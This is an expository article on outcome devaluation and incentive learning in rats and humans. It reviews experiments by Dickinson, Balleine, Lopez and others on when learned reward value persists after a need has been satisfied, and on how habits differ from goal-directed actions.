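# Incentive learning and outcome devaluation in rats: why learned reward value can persist after a need has been satisfied

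## What does an outcome devaluation experiment test?

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to find out why an animal performs an action it has learned for a reward. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food pellets, lowers the pellets' value to the rat without involving the lever, and then returns the lever and counts how often the rat presses it. Psychologists call the lever press an instrumental action, because the experimenter has arranged for it to produce something, and they call the pellet its outcome. If the rat presses less, it must have learned that pressing brings pellets and must be taking some account of the pellets' current value. If it doesn't press less, the result is harder to interpret.

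The obvious way to make food worth less to a rat is to feed it, but a fed rat may go on working for food it does not need. Earlier experience of eating that food when not hungry can stop it from doing so. Bernard Balleine, a psychologist then at Cambridge, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then gave half of them free access to food in their home cages. According to Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, the fed rats pressed as fast as rats that were still hungry, unless they had eaten the same pellets when not hungry before training began. Rats with that experience pressed less once fed. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) found the same thing in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*.

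### The chamber and the schedules

The experiments take place in an operant chamber, a small box inside a shell that keeps out sound and light. Lopez and colleagues used chambers with a retractable lever on the front wall. For one experiment they also lowered a chain through the roof, so that a rat could learn two actions, each with its own outcome. Between the lever and the chain was the magazine, the recess where food or fluid arrives, which the rat reached by pushing through a flap. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) fixed the flap open so that the rat did not have to push it. This matters because a change of need does not always affect flap pushing and lever pressing in the same way.

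Lopez and colleagues kept rats thirsty by withholding water for 22.5 hours a day. In the first two half-hour training sessions, the chamber had no lever. Tiny amounts of a sweet or starchy solution arrived at random moments, about once a minute, so that the rats learned where to find it. The researchers introduced the lever after these sessions.

Most experiments do not reward every lever press. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing the outcome, however long ago the last outcome came. On an interval schedule, an outcome becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. In *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) compare the ratio schedule to foraging at a source that never runs out, and the interval schedule to taking nectar, which runs out and then builds up again.

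The two schedules differ in what extra effort buys. Let *B* be the number of presses per minute and *Y* the number of outcomes per minute. On a ratio schedule

*Y* = *nB*,

where *n* is the chance that any one press pays off. If one press in twenty pays, 20 presses a minute earn one pellet and 40 earn two. For interval schedules a common formula is

*Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*),

where *t* is the average interval and *a* is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. As *B* grows, *Y* levels off at 1/*t*. With an average interval of half a minute, a rat can never earn much more than two pellets a minute, no matter how fast it presses. Anthony Dickinson, the Cambridge psychologist behind much of this research, has argued that rats learn what an action produces from the correlation between how fast they respond and how fast outcomes arrive. On that view an interval schedule teaches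 the lesson poorly, and the choice of schedule helps to decide what kind of behaviour the experimenter ends up testing.

### What might lie behind a lever press

Hunger is a primary motivational state, a bodily need set by physiology, as are thirst and salt depletion. When a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for pellets, the incentive value of the pellets is the worth the rat assigns to them when deciding whether to act for them. The experiments treat hunger and incentive value as separate, and leave open how hunger affects incentive value. Everyday talk doesn't separate them, since hungry animals want food and full ones do not.

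The rat's press is a goal-directed action if it depends on knowledge that pressing produces pellets and on the value the rat assigns to pellets. Perez and Dickinson describe this as a belief about cause and effect combined with a desire for the effect. The press is a habit if the chamber and the lever trigger it because pressing produced pellets there before, regardless of how much the rat values pellets now. In a habit, past pellets have strengthened the link between the situation and the response, but the pellet itself is not part of what the rat has learned. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe this strengthening as reinforcement "stamping in" the movement.

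If a tone regularly comes before a pellet, the rat will also start to approach the magazine when it hears the tone. This is a Pavlovian response, because the tone signals food and the rat need not have learned that approaching achieves anything. Experimenters therefore count magazine visits separately from lever presses.

Goal-directed and habitual lever presses look the same during training. The rat is hungry, it values the pellets and the lever delivers them, so both kinds of control produce brisk pressing. They produce different behavior only when the pellets lose their value.

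### Train, devalue, test

An early study by Christopher Adams and Dickinson (1981), which Perez and Dickinson use as their example, shows the standard design. In the first stage, hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind regardless of what they did. The rats thus came to know both foods, but only one depended on pressing the lever.

In the second stage, the experimenters removed the lever and paired one of the two foods with stomach illness until the rats would not eat it. For some rats this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for others it was the free food. Removing the lever matters because a rat that pressed, ate and then felt ill might learn something new about pressing, and avoid it for that reason. The second food matters because illness could also reduce pressing in general. Using two foods means that every rat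 becomes ill, and the groups differ only in whether the illness was paired with the food that pressing had earned.

In the third stage, called an extinction test, the rats can press the lever again but get no food. Adams and Dickinson found that the rats whose earned food had been devalued pressed less.

An outcome devaluation experiment measures how much a rat presses a lever for food in a session where the lever delivers none. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat would receive a pellet it now dislikes and press less from then on. Even a pure habit would weaken this way, so the experimenter could not tell whether the rat already knew what its presses led to or found out during the session. *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 rat study, shows how badly a rewarded test could mislead. Some rats received injections of lithium chloride, which causes illness, and learned to avoid the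 sucrose pellets they had been earning, while others received harmless salt solution. The two groups pressed alike when no pellets were available, but the rats with the aversion pressed less once the pellets came back. If the researchers had run only the second session, they would have mistaken a habit for a goal-directed action.

No pellets are delivered in an extinction test, so a fed rat cannot taste one and learn what it is worth now that the rat is no longer hungry. The rat has to rely on the value it learned earlier, and if that value is out of date, nothing in the session will correct it.

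One drawback of testing without reward is that every rat eventually presses less. Researchers therefore compare groups, and many keep the test short. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* (2013), the lever delivered no food for five minutes and then delivered it again for twenty-five, so the experimenters could compare pressing without and with feedback about the food's current value. A rewarded session at the end also helps check whether the devaluation worked. If rats work as hard as ever for a food even when they are receiving it, the attempt to devalue it may have failed, and steady pressing in the extinction test would then mean little. Lopez and colleagues added a rewarded session for this reason.

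### Illness, satiety and a change of need

Experimenters have three main ways of lowering an outcome's value. The most drastic is to make the rat ill by injecting it with lithium chloride after it eats or drinks the outcome. To ensure that any later change came from this pairing and not from the drug alone, Balleine and colleagues injected one group immediately after it had earned sucrose and another group six hours later. The delayed group received the same sucrose and drug, but too far apart for the drug to make the sucrose less valuable to the rats.

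Devaluation by satiety is gentler, and it wears off. Shortly before the test, the animal eats as much as it likes of the food it has been working for. In the 2013 cocaine study, the rats had an hour's access to more than 30 grams of pellets, either the kind they had earned or a control kind. The control food is essential because a full animal might press less whatever it had eaten. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* used the same method with mice. They filled up on their earned pellets on one day and on ordinary grain on another, each time before a five-minute extinction test, so every mouse served as its own comparison.

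The remaining method is to change the rat's need. The experimenter gives a hungry rat free access to food, gives a thirsty rat free access to water, or makes a hungry rat thirsty instead. Lopez and colleagues, for instance, trained water-deprived rats and then let half of them drink freely before the test.

These methods differ in whether the rat tastes the outcome in its new condition. A rat that eats its fill of the pellets it has worked for tastes them while becoming full. When an experimenter repeatedly pairs pellets with illness, the rat tastes them again after the first bout of sickness. But a rat that fills up on ordinary food in its home cage doesn't taste the pellets in its new condition unless the experimenter arranges it. Letting the rat consume the outcome in the new state after training, with no lever present, is called re-exposure, and doing the same before training is called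 pre-exposure. A change of need is therefore the method that lets an experimenter alter the body's need and the animal's experience of the food independently, and experiments using it produced the puzzle.

### Hull and Tolman on what hunger does

Two American psychologists of the mid-twentieth century had given accounts of motivation that lead to opposite expectations for the fed rat. Clark Hull, at Yale, held that bodily needs produce drive, and that drive energises whatever habits the animal has acquired. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, set this out as a system of equations. Reinforcement, in his theory, is the lessening of a need: when a response happens together with such a lessening, the link from the situation to the response grows stronger. The tendency to respond is then a product,

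*E* = *D* × *V* × *K* × *J* × *H*,

where *D* is drive, *V* reflects the intensity of the stimulus, *K* the amount of food given as reward, *J* the delay before it arrives, and *H* the strength of the habit. Because the terms multiply, a small *D* shrinks the whole product, however strong the habit may be. Hull even gave a curve for drive in a food-deprived animal. It climbs in a nearly straight line for the first three hours without food, reaches its highest point at about 59 hours, and has fallen to the threshold for responding by around 100, as starvation takes over.

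Hull's 1949 wording ties *D* to the drive present during learning. Lopez and colleagues, citing his 1943 book, interpret the theory as saying that performance depends directly on how deprived the animal is when tested, and later researchers have generally used it that way. A corollary in the 1949 paper also predicts less pressing, because it holds that a habit acquired under one level of drive weakens when the animal is tested under another. On either account, the fed rat should press more slowly at once, without having to taste anything first, because a Hullian habit depends on hunger even though it doesn't depend on the pellet's value.

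Hull also believed that hunger, thirst and other needs all contribute to a single general drive. If so, thirst should be able to maintain a response that a rat learned while hungry. Burton and Balleine note that in early experiments one need could substitute for another, but only up to a point.

Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, disliked mechanical theories of learning. In a 1952 autobiographical sketch, reprinted in Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), he complained that in these theories pleasure was "shot at" the animal "as from a squirt gun" after it had reached the goal. He accepted that motivation matters to learning, but doubted that a pleasure or relief that was already over could strengthen the right connections. He thought animals learn by achieving goals they want.

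In two 1949 papers, Tolman argued that an animal has to learn to want a particular thing in a particular state, by eating or drinking it in that state. Dickinson and his colleagues later named this process incentive learning. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, compare it to what Tolman had called the acquisition of "cathexes", roughly the attachments that a need forms to particular objects. On this view, feeding a rat does not by itself lower the value it assigns to the pellets. A rat that has eaten them only when hungry has learned only their value when hungry, so it should keep pressing for them after it has been fed.

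One can credit the rat with knowledge of its goals without siding with Tolman. One could hold that the rat knows pressing brings pellets, and that its present hunger sets the value of pellets directly, with no further learning. Under this theory, as under Hull's, a fed rat should press less straight away. A drop in pressing would therefore not have distinguished between the two theories, whereas steady pressing counts against both.

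### Two reasons to keep pressing

Steady pressing does not settle the matter in Tolman's favour either, because a rat could keep working for pellets it no longer needs for two reasons. The press may be a habit that does not depend on the pellets' value, so lowering that value has no effect on it. Or the press may be goal-directed, but based on a value that the rat learned while hungry and has had no occasion to revise. The two rats would behave the same way in a single extinction test. They should differ after eating the pellets while full, because this gives the goal-directed rat a new value to act on but leaves the other rat's habit unchanged.

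## How did devaluation experiments separate habits from goal-directed actions?

In 1980 Christopher Adams reported an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for sucrose. He then made the sucrose aversive to some of them, but in an extinction test these rats pressed as much as the others. Their pressing seemed not to depend on what the sucrose was worth to them, as though they had learned to press without learning that pressing produced sucrose.

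A year later, Adams and Dickinson (1981) found the opposite in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*: rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than control rats with an aversion to food they had received free. The result was the same whether the rats ate the two foods on separate days or in strict alternation within each session. Rewarded sessions afterwards confirmed that the two groups' aversions were equally strong. If the control rats' aversion had been weaker, that alone might have explained why they pressed more.

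Adams (1982) then found that the result depended on the amount of training. Rats with moderate training on a ratio schedule pressed less for a devalued food, while rats with extensive training, which psychologists call overtraining, pressed as often as before (Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2022, *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*). The finding suggested that a lever press starts as a goal-directed action and turns into a habit with repetition, and this became the standard account.

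### Why the schedule matters

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) showed that the reward schedule, as well as the length of training, influenced whether rats kept pressing for devalued food. They trained rats on either a ratio or an interval schedule and then devalued the food. Devaluation reduced pressing after ratio training, but the rats trained on the interval schedule kept pressing.

This fits Dickinson's view that rats learn what an action produces from how closely the rate of reward follows the rate of pressing. With an average interval of half a minute, and *a* set to 1 for illustration, the formula for interval schedules gives 1.82 pellets a minute at 20 presses a minute and 1.90 at 40. Doubling the rate of pressing therefore earns the rat only about 5 percent more food. This gives it little chance to learn that pressing controls how much food it gets, so a habit can take over.

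The same reasoning applies to overtraining. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, and if that rate hardly varies, the rat no longer experiences getting more food by pressing faster, even on a ratio schedule. A choice of levers should also protect against habit, because a rat that moves between two levers keeps stopping and starting on each. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this by Kosaki and Dickinson in 2010. Rats with two levers available at once, each producing a different food, remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training on interval schedules. Rats that had one lever, and received the other food without having to press for it, formed habits.

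Perez and Dickinson later turned the idea into a model in which two systems contribute to each press. The goal-directed system tracks the correlation between the rate of pressing and the rate of reward. The habit system strengthens pressing whenever a reward closely follows a press, by an amount that depends on how far the reward differs from what the animal expected. The model adds the two outputs. Devaluing the food can therefore reduce pressing without stopping it, because the habit system's output remains.

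Schedule effects can appear within a single animal. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* (2013), the same mice pressed a lever on a ratio schedule in one setting and on an interval schedule in another. After eating their fill of the food they had been earning, healthy mice pressed less in the ratio setting but not in the interval setting. Differences between individual mice cannot explain this, though the statistical evidence that the two settings differed was borderline.

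In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Phil Reed, a psychologist at Swansea University, offers another explanation of the schedule effect. Animals and people tend to respond in bursts. Reed proposes that starting a burst is a habit triggered by the setting, while the responses within it are goal-directed. Ratio schedules produce more responses per burst, so more of the responding would be sensitive to devaluation.

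Reed tested this with students who played an investment game. Each key press invested money in one of two fictitious countries, and Reed then announced that one country's currency had fallen to a thousandth of its value. On ratio schedules, this devaluation reduced pressing within bursts but not how often students started a burst. On interval schedules, its effects were limited. In two further experiments, devaluation had an effect only when returns depended more strongly on pressing and the students had learned to vary their speed. Dickinson's account also predicts that result, so Reed's proposal refines that account more than it contradicts it.

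### Evidence from brain lesions

If habits and goal-directed actions depend on different systems, brain damage should be able to remove one and leave the other. Researchers found this in the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Watson and colleagues report that rats press a lever habitually when the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, stops working. When the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, stops working, habitual pressing becomes sensitive to the food's value again.

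Two neighbouring areas of the rat's prefrontal cortex show a similar division. Killcross and Coutureau (2003) found that rats need the prelimbic cortex for goal-directed pressing and the infralimbic cortex for habits. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), damage to the infralimbic cortex prevents a habit from overriding the original goal-directed control. If overtrained rats with this damage still respond to devaluation, overtraining cannot have erased their knowledge of what pressing produces, which behaviour alone could not show. In an undamaged rat, the habit must be overriding that knowledge.

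Finding that damage to two brain areas has opposite effects is stronger evidence than finding one effect in one area. If damage only made rats insensitive to what their food is worth, they might just be too impaired to cope with a demanding test, but it is hard to see how general impairment could make an overtrained rat more sensitive. Computer scientists draw a related distinction between model-based and model-free learning, and many researchers have tried to match it to the distinction between goal-directed actions and habits.

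The anatomy is less clear than the behaviour. The prelimbic cortex connects with the dorsomedial striatum, as one would expect if both serve goal-directed action, but *Goals and Habits in the Brain* notes that no one has found a direct connection from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum. Researchers also disagree about which part of the monkey or human brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic cortex. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022), rats learned a fixed sequence of actions, a skill one might expect to become habitual. Damage to the two parts of the striatum had opposite effects on this learning, but damage to either prefrontal area had no effect.

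Other parts of the cortex also matter. In the 2013 premotor study, mice with damage to the premotor cortex kept pressing regardless of devaluation in both settings, although they ate as much as healthy mice when they had free access to the food. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) discusses some evidence from humans. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, had particular difficulty changing their behaviour when the goal changed.

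### Does overtraining reliably create habits in animals?

Recent experiments still reproduce the standard result under the right conditions. Murphy, Krick and colleagues (2025), in *Corticosterone accelerates behavioral inflexibility via plasticity-related gene expression in the dorsal striatum*, trained mice to press for sugar pellets on interval schedules. Some mice had three sessions on the final schedule and others had eight. The researchers let them eat the pellets freely for an hour and a half, then counted their presses for ten minutes without reward. Mice with three sessions pressed well below their earlier rate, while mice with eight did not. Mice that had been drinking corticosterone, a stress hormone, kept pressing even after the shorter training.

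Watson and colleagues note that researchers have had difficulty reproducing Adams's 1982 finding on ratio schedules. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule. They pressed less if they drank alcohol before the test, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100, and the additional training did not reliably weaken this effect. With more training, some rats became more sensitive to devaluation and others less.

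Long practice can also make an action automatic without making it insensitive to reward. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater (2019) trained rats on a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days. Devaluation affected both groups equally on an overall measure of how often they performed the sequence.

Even on interval schedules, sensitivity to devaluation does not always fall steadily with training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats that had only two or eight sessions ignored devaluation. Rats with sixteen sessions responded to it, but the effect disappeared after more extended training. The rats with two sessions had probably not yet learned what pressing produces, since two sessions are hardly enough to form an ingrained habit.

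Hu and colleagues expected frequent rewards to favour goal-directed control, because an earlier experiment with a single lever had suggested this. They gave 24 rats fifteen sessions with two levers presented in turn, each producing a different food. For half the rats, a reward became available every 15 seconds on average. For the others, the average interval rose to 90 seconds after the first few days. Contrary to the prediction, devaluation did not affect how much the frequently rewarded rats pressed, while the others pressed less for the devalued food.

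By the end of training, the frequently rewarded rats had earned about 1,400 rewards and the others about 470. To test whether this difference mattered, Hu and colleagues swapped the totals in a second experiment, so that rats on the 15-second schedule earned about 470 rewards and rats on the 90-second schedule about 1,400. Both groups responded to devaluation. In these experiments, therefore, habits formed only when rats earned a large number of rewards at a high rate.

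Signals can make habits form much faster. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), the lever slid into the chamber at the start of each trial, signaling that a press would be rewarded. Thirteen rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session of this training but insensitive by the sixth. Watson and colleagues suggest that a clear signal gives the response a specific cue to become associated with. In many two-lever experiments, the only cues are the levers and the general surroundings.

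In some of these experiments, repetition makes actions insensitive to devaluation, but the effect depends heavily on the schedule, the number of actions available and whether a cue signals the reward. Researchers who want to study habits usually choose one lever, an interval schedule and devaluation by illness, so their results are a poor guide to how easily habits form under other conditions.

### Attempts to overtrain people

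For years, the only laboratory demonstration of an overtraining effect in people came from Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009). Their 31 participants pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips in a brain scanner, then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. After one day of training, participants pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, but after three days of training they kept pressing for it.

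de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to produce such an effect. The experiments, which they ran between 2011 and 2016, included two attempts to repeat Tricomi's.

| Task | People | Less training | More training | Method of devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist |
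| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removing one earpiece |
| Pressing a key for coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Announcing that some coins now cost points |
| Pressing a key for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Letting people eat their fill of one snack |
| Pressing a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Letting people eat their fill of one snack |

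In every experiment, people responded less for the devalued outcome, and extra training did not reliably weaken that effect. In the shock task, responding fell by 74 percent for the disconnected wrist and by 2 percent for the other. In New York, people trained for three days cut their pressing for the devalued snack by 0.40 presses a second, while people trained for one day cut theirs by 0.24, though both figures varied widely between individuals.

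The data from the coin task and the two snack experiments were about four times as likely if training made no difference to the effect of devaluation as if it did, but for shock and noise the evidence was close to even. de Wit and colleagues point out that three days may be too short to form a habit, since one diary study found that this took people 66 days on average. In their replications, they reminded participants each morning that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks, whereas Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day.

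Two more teams repeated Tricomi's experiment. Pool and colleagues ran it at several sites, and Gera and colleagues put their participants in a scanner, in case the scanner's noise and stress had contributed to the original result. Neither team found an effect of further training. Pool and colleagues also found that about two thirds of individual participants pressed roughly equally for both snacks, even after only one day of training. They suggested that a single day of the task is enough to create habits, so further training would have no effect.

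Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think many of these people were still acting on purpose. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings immediately. They might have wanted the snack for later, hoped to do well in the experiment, or stopped eating before they were really full. To avoid this problem, the researchers used money. Their 107 participants earned diamonds and gold bars, which were initially worth the same. Participants were then told that one of the two would now reduce their pay.

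Training again made no reliable difference to the effect of devaluation. This time 71 of the 107 people were in the group that clearly adjusted its pressing, including 56 percent of those with one day of training and 77 percent of those with three. If habits had already reached full strength after one day, most people with one day of training should have been insensitive to devaluation, but most of them adjusted.

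The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two earlier teams. People whose liking for the eaten snack had fallen less also tended to change their pressing less, but the correlations were small (0.20 and 0.28, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked people identically). Imperfect devaluation probably accounts for some, but not all, of the apparent habits. Announcing a loss of money may also make people stop and think, a concern that de Wit and colleagues had raised about their own coin task. This could have hidden habits that were able to appear in the snack experiments.

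Contingency degradation is another standard test for habits. The experimenter leaves the reward's value alone and changes the relation between action and reward, for instance so that responding now prevents a reward. A habit should persist for a while under this treatment too, but Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, could not detect habits in people this way either.

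Some newer methods have succeeded in showing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a phone game that people played in their daily lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, although the most engaged players, who had the most practice and earned the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports that overtraining had an effect within a session of about an hour. The first version of the task excluded roughly half of the participants. A revised version excluded about 30 percent, but the effect was slightly less reliable. Nobody has yet checked whether people who show habits in this task also show them in other tasks or in everyday life.

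### Steady pressing as a null result

A weakness of all this research is that the standard test has no positive sign of a habit. Researchers infer a habit when devaluation fails to change behaviour, but an experiment can fail to find a change for many reasons. According to Watson and colleagues, an animal might be confused, might not have learned which action produces which food, or might be trying things out after noticing that rewards have stopped. Many animal experiments are also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The length of the test matters too, because the difference between groups shrinks as pressing declines.

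The psychologist Jan De Houwer goes further and questions whether habits are needed to explain these results. Regular cinema-goers will eat stale popcorn in a cinema, and psychologists have treated this as a classic example of habit. De Houwer points out that these people may feel that popcorn completes the outing, even if it is stale. Their behaviour would then be goal-directed, and the experimenter would have misidentified the goal.

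Defenders of the two-system account have looked for evidence that does not depend on the absence of a devaluation effect. In *Stimulus control of habits*, the rats that kept pressing despite their aversion to the pellets had two levers, and signals marked which one would be rewarded. In the extinction test they still chose the lever that matched the signal, which confused or exploring rats should not have done. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), mice with extensive training kept pressing for a devalued reward but licked less and checked the magazine less, so the devaluation had evidently worked on them.

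An experiment by Ruth Colwill (1994) comes closest to showing directly that a signal can be linked to a response. As Watson and colleagues describe it, rats first learned to make one response, such as poking their noses into a hole, when a light came on, and another, such as pulling a handle, when a tone sounded. Both responses earned the same reward. The rats then learned, without the light or tone, to press a lever for sucrose and pull a chain for a starchy solution. They also learned that poking now earned sucrose and pulling the handle earned the starchy solution.

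During the test, the light affected lever pressing and the tone affected chain pulling, although the rats had never pressed the lever or pulled the chain with either signal present. Both signals had originally led to the same reward, so that reward could not explain their different effects. The light must have been linked to poking, which was linked to sucrose, which was linked to the lever.

Time pressure can expose a learned response that people normally suppress when they have time to think. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) trained people to press a different key for each of four symbols, then swapped two of the keys. People who had practised for 4,000 trials over four days often pressed the old key when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare. They pressed the correct key when given more time, and people with little practice did not make these slips. Repetition had strengthened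 the old response, but a test without time pressure would not have revealed this. This may plausibly explain many of the failures with people, although the experiment changed which key was correct and did not devalue a reward.

Watson and colleagues note that researchers detect habits more reliably when they devalue food through illness than when they let animals eat their fill. Being full may act like a change of surroundings and bring an overtrained action back under goal-directed control. This complicates any experiment that combines overtraining with a change in hunger, because feeding a rat before the test changes the rat's condition as well as its interest in the pellets.

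## Does a rat that is no longer hungry stop working for food?

Dickinson and G. R. Dawson avoided the side effects of feeding in experiments published in 1988 and 1989. They switched the rats from hunger to thirst and compared two actions that had produced different rewards.

While hungry, the rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for dry food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. A hungry rat has reason to want both, since sugar is also food, but a thirsty rat should prefer the solution because only the solution is a drink.

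Dickinson and Dawson then made the rats thirsty and gave them an extinction test. Lopez and colleagues report that the rats favoured the action that had produced the solution, but only if they had already consumed the solution and the pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the type of reward made no difference to how much they responded. If thirst set the value of a drink directly, rats that knew which action had produced the solution should have favoured that action even without the experience.

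The inexperienced rats had the same training as the experienced rats, so they had the same chance to learn which action produced the drink. According to the essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, the experienced rats received pellets and solution from time to time while thirsty, in sessions before training. No lever or chain was present, so they could not practise either action while thirsty. The inexperienced rats had the same sessions while hungry, so they lacked only the experience of consuming these rewards while thirsty.

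Shipley and Colwill (1996) did not get this result. They used a weaker sucrose solution and found that thirsty rats favoured the sucrose action without special experience. Dickinson and Balleine then diluted their own solution and found the same. They suggested that very dilute sucrose tastes much like water, which every laboratory rat has drunk while thirsty. If so, the rats had learned what such a drink is worth to a thirsty animal before the experiment began. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because no experimenter knows everything a rat has tasted, or how hungry or thirsty it was at the time.

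### Feeding hungry rats and depriving fed ones

Dickinson and Dawson had replaced one need with another. Balleine (1992) ran five experiments that changed how hungry rats were, to test whether experience with the reward also matters when a single need rises or falls. In these experiments, fed rats kept pressing for pellets unless they had eaten them earlier when not hungry.

Balleine kept other rats hungry for the test, on a schedule of 22.5 hours a day without food. Half of them had also eaten the pellets earlier when they were not hungry, but they pressed as fast as the other half. If familiarity alone had made the pellets less attractive, these rats should have slowed down too. Balleine found the same pattern with maltodextrin, a starchy solution, as the reward.

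Other experiments in the series increased hunger. Rats learned to press for a food that was new to them while they had unlimited ordinary food, and Balleine then deprived them of food. According to *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999), hunger had no detectable effect on how fast these rats pressed. Rats that had eaten the new food while hungry before the test pressed significantly faster. The food had to be new because a rat that had already eaten it while hungry would have known its value in that state.

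The result with hungry rats is perhaps the more surprising of the two, since it is easier to imagine a full rat carrying on with what it was doing. The hungry rats had learned that pressing a lever produced food, but they pressed no faster than they would have on a full stomach. Hull's theory predicts that they would press faster, and so does the view that hunger immediately raises the value of any food the rat knows about.

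Fed rats quickly stop working for food once they can taste it. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reports that Balleine's fed rats stopped pressing the lever after a few trials when it still delivered food.

However, some of the things a rat does to get food change with its hunger even without this experience. In Balleine's experiments, a change in hunger immediately altered how often the rats pushed through the magazine flap, even when it did not affect how often they pressed the lever.

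### A worked example with thirst

Lopez and colleagues tested thirst in the same way, using 32 rats in two experiments of 16. The reward was maltodextrin with lemon juice in one experiment and sucrose with a little bitter quinine in the other. The results did not differ reliably, so the researchers combined them, giving four groups of eight.

For six days, every rat alternated between a day without water and a day with water freely available. Half the rats spent half an hour in a separate cage, where they could drink the solution, on each thirsty day. The other half did so on each day with water. All the rats therefore had three sessions with the solution and were thirsty equally often. The groups differed only in whether they were thirsty when they drank it.

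This design improves on comparing rats that have tasted a reward with rats that have not, because every rat was equally familiar with the solution. Every rat was also familiar with the change from thirst to having plenty of water, so if some rats later ignored that change, it was not because it was new to them.

All the rats then learned to press the lever while thirsty. They had four half-hour sessions, in which the average interval before another reward became available rose from 2 seconds to 15 and then to 30. After the last session, half of each group had free access to water while the others stayed on the deprivation schedule. The next day, every rat could press the lever for half an hour, but pressing earned no reward.

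Each group's label gives the rats' level of thirst when they drank the solution before training, followed by their thirst during the test. "High" means thirsty and "low" means that they had free access to water. High/Low rats, for example, were thirsty when they drank the solution before training but not during the test.

| Group | State when first drinking the solution | State at test | Presses in last training session | Test presses as a percentage of last training session |
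|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low/Low | Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 314 | 40 |
| High/Low | Thirsty | Not thirsty | 271 | 107 |
| Low/High | Not thirsty | Thirsty | 293 | 66 |
| High/High | Thirsty | Thirsty | 301 | 53 |

The top two rows give the most informative comparison. Both groups had drunk the same solution, learned to press for it while thirsty and then had free water before the test. The Low/Low rats had already drunk the solution when they were not thirsty, and their pressing fell to 40 percent of its earlier level. The High/Low rats had not, and they pressed slightly more than in training. Pressing can increase even in an extinction test, perhaps because a rat that receives no reward does not have to stop and drink it.

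The High/Low group had the highest percentage, but if thirst controlled pressing directly, both top groups should have pressed less than both bottom groups. Habit cannot explain the difference between the top groups either, because they had the same training. If pressing had become a habit in both, the value the Low/Low rats had learned for the solution would not have affected it.

In their main statistical test, the researchers compared the Low/Low group with the other three groups combined. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in twenty. The other three groups did not differ reliably from one another.

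These figures are uncertain because each group had only eight rats. Incentive learning theory predicts that High/Low rats should press about as much as High/High rats, but their percentage was twice as high. The researchers treated this as chance variation, although on the raw number of presses the difference between High/Low and the two thirsty groups was fairly close to statistical significance. The high figure also helped the main test by raising the average with which the researchers compared the Low/Low group. The Low/Low and High/High groups differed by only 13 percentage points, and the researchers did not report a separate test of that difference. This experiment would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing because Balleine had found the same pattern with hunger.

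### Did free water make the solution less valuable?

Lopez and colleagues ended with a half-hour session to check whether free water had lowered the solution's value. The lever delivered the solution again, and each rat remained in the same state as during the test.

The non-thirsty rats now pressed at 71 percent of their training level in the Low/Low group and 77 percent in the High/Low group. The thirsty rats pressed at 96 percent in the Low/High group and 85 percent in the High/High group. The difference between thirsty and non-thirsty rats was statistically reliable for these percentages but not for the raw rates, which varied widely between animals.

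Free water had therefore reduced the solution's value, though not by much. The rats that were not thirsty still pressed about three quarters as much as before for a flavoured, nourishing drink. The large gap between the Low/Low and High/Low groups had also almost disappeared. Earlier experience mattered much less once the rats could drink the solution than when they had to rely on what they remembered about it.

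### Does the rat know which action the value applies to?

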